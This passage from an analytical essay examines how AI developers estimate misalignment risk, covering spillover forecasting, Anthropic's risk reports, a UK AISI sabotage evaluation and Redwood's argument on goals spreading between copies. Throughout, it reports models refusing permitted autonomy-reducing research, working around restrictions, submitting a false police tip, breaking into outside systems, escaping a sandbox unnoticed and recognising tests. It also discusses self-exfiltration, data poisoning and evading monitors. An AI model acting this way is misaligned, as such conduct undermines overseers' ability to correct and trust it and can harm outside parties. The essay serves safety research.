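μ̂ is the average change in the failure after harmless fine-tuning, σ̂ is the standard deviation of those changes, and K is a multiplier for each model. They chose K so that harmless datasets the calculation hadn't used would exceed the minimum at most 5% of the time. If harmless training raised deception by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a K of 2, only a rise of more than 1.3 points would count.

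Chen and colleagues' forecaster starts by using an AI to identify problems in a sample of the dataset. Another step scores how strongly the examples push toward a particular failure and how broadly they push toward misbehavior in general. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical model, combines these scores with how often that kind of failure increased in other cases and how often the target model already gave misaligned answers. They fitted the regression to 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using new datasets. The failure increased in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%.

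The table compares forecasts by two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an increase received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better.

| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |
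| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| An open model trained on the benchmark | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| 22% for every case | 0.5 | about 0.173 |
| 50% for every case | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The constant forecast of 22% is a demanding comparison because nobody would know that figure in advance, but the forecaster still beat it by a little under a quarter. Leading models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for a probability, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked about their own future behavior did slightly worse than chance. The forecaster also beat a simpler method that used the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data. In this benchmark, reading the data seems to have been more useful than knowing how it had affected weaker models.

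Multiple-choice answers are a limited measure of how a model behaves. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. All the datasets in the filtering and forecasting tests were small, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning. The stronger models were only moderately stronger than the weaker ones, and all of them were well behind the leading models of 2026.

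### From a confirmed trend to a much stronger model

These studies meet the skeptics' demand in one respect, since researchers can check their predictions on existing models. A contest described by megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, also addressed the complaint that theorists explain results only afterwards, because entrants submitted their theories before the organizers published their data. The theories covered how training a model to have more or less of one tendency would affect its others, and the experiment tested 24 tendencies. The best entries had rank correlations of about 0.3 with the results, where 0 means no information and 0.85 was the highest achievable score, so the theories were only somewhat informative.

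The predictions tested so far are much more modest than the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. A rise in reward-seeking is weak evidence for that claim, because Barnett and his co-founders, who reject it, expect reward hacking too.

To apply a confirmed trend to a much stronger model, researchers must assume that the same training pressures will still be present and that the trait will still cause the same kind of behavior. But developers can change the pressures. For example, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, to study whether the good behavior would extend beyond the training tasks. If it does, more RL will not necessarily lead to more misbehavior. The starting model can also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect,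 in which RL amplifies tendencies already common when it begins.

The assumption about behavior is harder to check. A model might want a high score for its own sake, or it might please its grader only to protect some other goal until the grader loses power over it. Højmark and colleagues point out that their definition doesn't distinguish these cases while oversight is present. Two models could have the same score on their measure and then act very differently once they could escape control. As Barak hoped, testing the theory on gradually stronger models would support each next step, but only while all of the models remained under oversight.

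Even where the assumption holds, a theory of training predicts the direction of a change more easily than a rate. In the Price equation with fixed responses, the sign of the covariance is enough to tell whether a trait will spread. How common the trait becomes also depends on its starting frequency, the strength of the pressure and the length of training. If training multiplies the odds of some misbehavior by 2.7, a rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 2.7 in 100,000, but a rate of 50% becomes about 73%. Converting either figure into a rate for real use would also require the deployment distribution. OpenAI could approximate that distribution for GPT-5.4 from past traffic, but nobody has it for a product with new capabilities.

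Correctly predicting whether a change in training will raise or lower a model's rate of misbehavior is weaker evidence for a theory than correctly predicting the rate itself, because a coin toss would get the direction right half the time. Researchers need many such predictions, recorded in advance, before a good record is strong evidence for the theory. A developer choosing between two training recipes could use a reliable forecast that one of them will produce more deception, but someone deciding whether to release the resulting model would still need to know how often it deceives.

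## Risk reports that judge one model without a population rate

Developers deploy new models without knowing how often they will deceive people. To justify this, they argue that one named model, used in stated ways, is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic has published several such arguments since 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the risk reports under its safety policy "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it expresses their verdicts in words such as "very low".

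### A verdict of "very low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic asks whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm later. A model that writes much of an AI company's code could weaken safety research or help a future model escape control. The report does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

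Anthropic considers six ways the model could cause harm. The model could do poor work on safety research in general, undermine particular safety projects, plant hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use, or poison those models' training data. It could also copy itself to outside computers or keep an unauthorized copy running inside the company.

According to the report, Anthropic's staff relied on the model heavily that April for coding, generating data and long tasks with tools, sometimes with little human involvement. A small group of customers had access, but the general public did not, so Anthropic left out pathways that depend on outside use. The model could not change access permissions, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions on the list, so Anthropic could not rely on missing affordances to rule out any pathway.

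In place of a rate, Anthropic splits the question in two:

P(harm) = P(attempt) · P(success | attempt)

Anthropic's case that an attempt is unlikely starts with earlier models, which it argues were too poor at keeping secrets to hide consistent harmful goals through heavy use. It says it would have expected to see warning signs. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier models had been of theirs. Anthropic also inspected its training tasks and fixed many that rewarded cheating, but it missed some and had not measured how well the inspection worked. A separate search for tasks that might reward gaining power found nothing concerning.

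The argument that an attempt would fail depends on monitoring and security. Here Anthropic admits errors in its own processes and says the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models. It had also seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had occasionally tried to hide what they did.

Anthropic considers harm large enough to, for example, raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. It judges the probability of contributing to such harm to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

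### Four models at a simulated AI company

Part of the evidence about attempts has to come from staged tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research, which covers two of Anthropic's six pathways.

Each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the results of tool calls. To make the workplace convincing, the researchers imitated the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the work would change the tested model, and whether a user was present. Some aims were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics, while others were likely to provoke resistance, such as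 making a model less inclined to preserve itself.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people who reviewed flagged transcripts judged them false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to help with research that would reduce models' autonomy. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the team format descriptions of the scenarios for this study.

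Counting was awkward even in a test the researchers controlled, because one scenario could have several branches. The model playing the user could rewind a conversation and try another approach, and often did so after a refusal or a remark about being tested. Suppose a scenario has four branches, and the tested model refuses only in the first. Its refusal rate is 0% if only the last branch counts, 100% if a refusal in any branch counts, and 25% if the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues reported these measures separately.

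They list four things their tests could miss:

- A model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping notice, or after some trigger they did not try.
- It might do so in kinds of research they did not include.
- It might recognize the scenarios as tests. On ordinary coding tasks the models could barely distinguish the simulation from real sessions, but they found the sabotage scenarios easier to identify.
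- It might cause harm in another way, such as poisoning data.

Wider testing would help with the second and fourth, but it would help less with a model that waits for a safe opportunity to misbehave. The researchers so describe their result as initial evidence about one model's propensities, not as a general assurance.

The clean result is also limited to these models running in an imitation of Claude Code, and another scaffold could change it. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how well models help users check answers in different scaffolds, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot. None of the 16 benchmarks they audited measured this kind of help, so good results on them would not reveal such differences.

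They propose that anyone who claims a system is aligned should state which deployed configurations the evidence supports. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview comes fairly close. It names the uses and the access, and it draws on monitoring and on experience inside the company as well as tests of the model. The criticism applies more strongly to a benchmark score published alone.

### A million sessions that are not separate trials

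Even an accurate description of the model, scaffold and uses leaves out how the uses affect one another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that tests before release measure only the motives a model starts with. A model with good motives might adopt a bad goal in a rare situation during deployment, for instance when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task. It could then pass that goal to its copies through code, memory files or other text they read. A copy with enough access might rewrite the other copies' instructions.

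Redwood considers this quite unlikely for current models, but it thinks such spread needs less ability than deceiving testers throughout training, because the bad goal doesn't have to exist during the tests.

The effect of linked uses is easy to calculate. Suppose each session has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, and people run a million sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

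1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the sessions are perfectly linked, either all fail or none do, and the chance of any failure is one in a million. The table adds a case in between, where groups of 1,000 sessions share a memory.

| How sessions are linked | Chance of at least one failure | Sessions that fail together | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| In groups of 1,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
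| All linked | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The misbehavior rate is the same in every row, so a developer can't tell from it whether to prepare for scattered single failures or for a tiny chance of a million at once. A million simultaneous failures could be far worse than a million separate ones, since copies that fail together might also help one another.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when sessions are linked. By the rule of three, 300,000 independent sessions without a failure put the rate below 1 in 100,000. If those sessions came in linked groups of 1,000, they count as 300 trials, and the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1%. If all of them were linked, they count as one trial, and the limit is 95%.

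Redwood's scenario is worse than any row of the table because failures spread between sessions, which raises the failure rate. Suppose each session has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a failure, and each failure then spreads to 1,000 other sessions. Across a million sessions, the chance of at least one failure is still about 63%, but the expected number of failed sessions rises to about 1,000, or one in every thousand. Testers who run each session separately would measure only the chance that a session starts a failure.

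Redwood's example of spread is Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, though S.K. blamed the company's instructions for it. The break-ins by Claude models were also linked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) groups them into four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them. Dividing seven runs by 481 million transcripts therefore treats the results of one partner's mistake as independent events.

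Among the company reports that Redwood examined, only the one on Mythos Preview explicitly discussed whether a goal could spread between copies of a model. Anthropic isn't worried yet because the model plans and hides too poorly to spread a goal for long without being noticed. Redwood largely agrees, but it expects that weakness to disappear soon and complains that the report's later sections, including the overall rating, never return to the subject. It asked Anthropic to add a separate pathway for spread between copies and to assess whether a model's motives stay stable while it is in use. Anthropic's August 2026 report has eight pathways, including two new ones for harm inside other AI developers and governments, but still none for spread between copies.

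### Two decisions made without a rate

Companies had to act on incomplete evidence of this kind twice in the autumn of 2026. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

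The reported reason was a failed standard, with no denominator drawn from expected use. A comparison between models can justify such a decision anyway. If a new model misbehaves at least as often as the old one in every situation tested, then its rate over those situations is at least as high whatever weights anyone gives them:

m(x; new) ≥ m(x; old) for every x implies r(new) ≥ r(old) for every D

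If the new model is worse in some situations and better in others, the overall comparison again depends on how much weight each situation gets. The public reports don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra was mixed in this way.

On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune described one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

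These were existence claims, reported without a rate. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That decision didn't need a rate either, because without live access, situations in which a test could reach a real website have a weight of zero, and the model's chance of misbehaving in them no longer matters for the tests. But customers may still give the model internet access, and the tests no longer cover live internet use. The overlap condition fails for those uses unless Anthropic can imitate the internet well enough.

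Both companies chose to restrict something, and a few bad cases can justify a restriction. Approving a model for release requires much more evidence because it implies a claim about everything the model might do in use.

### What could have shown the verdict to be wrong

A verdict such as "very low" is almost impossible to check against outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe and "low" means 1%. If one model contributes to no catastrophe, the likelihood ratio between the two ratings is close to 1. Over 300 comparable and independent models, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 74% at the lower figure and 5% at the higher one. A clean record would separate the two ratings only at that scale, and no company will have 300 comparable models.

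The premises behind the verdict are easier to test, and later evidence has weakened one of them. In its April report, Anthropic reasoned that it would have seen warning signs if Claude Opus 4.6 or earlier models had been pursuing harmful goals. In August, it discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system in January. Anthropic had therefore missed a serious action for about seven months, including when it wrote the report. The break-in doesn't show that the model had a harmful goal, since the model had been told it was in a simulation.

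Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the premises more explicit by setting out eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. The report also divides expected harm into three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown but widespread, and unknown and limited to certain contexts. For each kind k,

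expected harm = P(k) · H(k) · u(k)

where P is the probability that it occurs, H the harm expected if it does, and u the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He objects that the context for the third kind could be a model's confidence that it isn't being tested, or a chance to gain a great deal, which would make this kind the most dangerous and the least likely to be found by tests. He also asks why Anthropic trusts itself to notice trouble when it found the break-ins only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

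Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its first claim, about covert capability, did. This makes covert capability a good target for a skeptic, especially since researchers can test it on existing models. In December, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 slipped out of a weak sandbox unnoticed more often than earlier models did. That is direct evidence about covert capability, but it concerns a later model than the August report covers.

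Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the new rating reflected greater uncertainty. But without figures, readers can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. In June, Anthropic had corrected the summary of an earlier safety report, which gave the risk as "low" where the body gave it as "very low", and readers can't tell from the words alone how much that mistake mattered.

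Outside review has helped only a little so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's written argument can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't independently count the incidents.

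The charge of unfalsifiability therefore only partly applies to a report limited to a named model, setting and period. Such a report makes claims about existing systems that others could show to be false, which is what Barnett and his co-founders ask of theories of doom. The overall rating is harder to refute. Anthropic could make it more testable by giving a probability range and stating beforehand how much particular findings would change it.

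### The model that comes next

The limits that make such a report testable also restrict how far it applies to the model's successors. In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tried to extend the verdict to later models that met certain conditions. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) noted Anthropic's claim that the report covered future models within a stated scope. Like the stress ranges that Deming had engineers state, the conditions are useful for judging a near copy but not the models that differ most.

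Anthropic has since limited its claims about future models. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview report, it amended the passage on future models to clarify that it meant only failures similar to those already found, not all future alignment risks. The August report covers only models that existed by mid-July and how they might corrupt later ones. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that abilities and propensities will change suddenly as models grow. thezvi would have liked a forecast of the risk from future models and the safeguards they will need.

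Anthropic responds by continuing to write new reports. This suits Barak's sequence of gradually stronger models, as long as each report is finished before its model can do irreparable harm. But part of the evidence comes from trial use inside the company, where Mythos Preview already had the opportunity to do most of what the report was meant to rule out. Anthropic therefore has to let a successor do some of this internal work before it can learn whether the successor is safe enough to do it.
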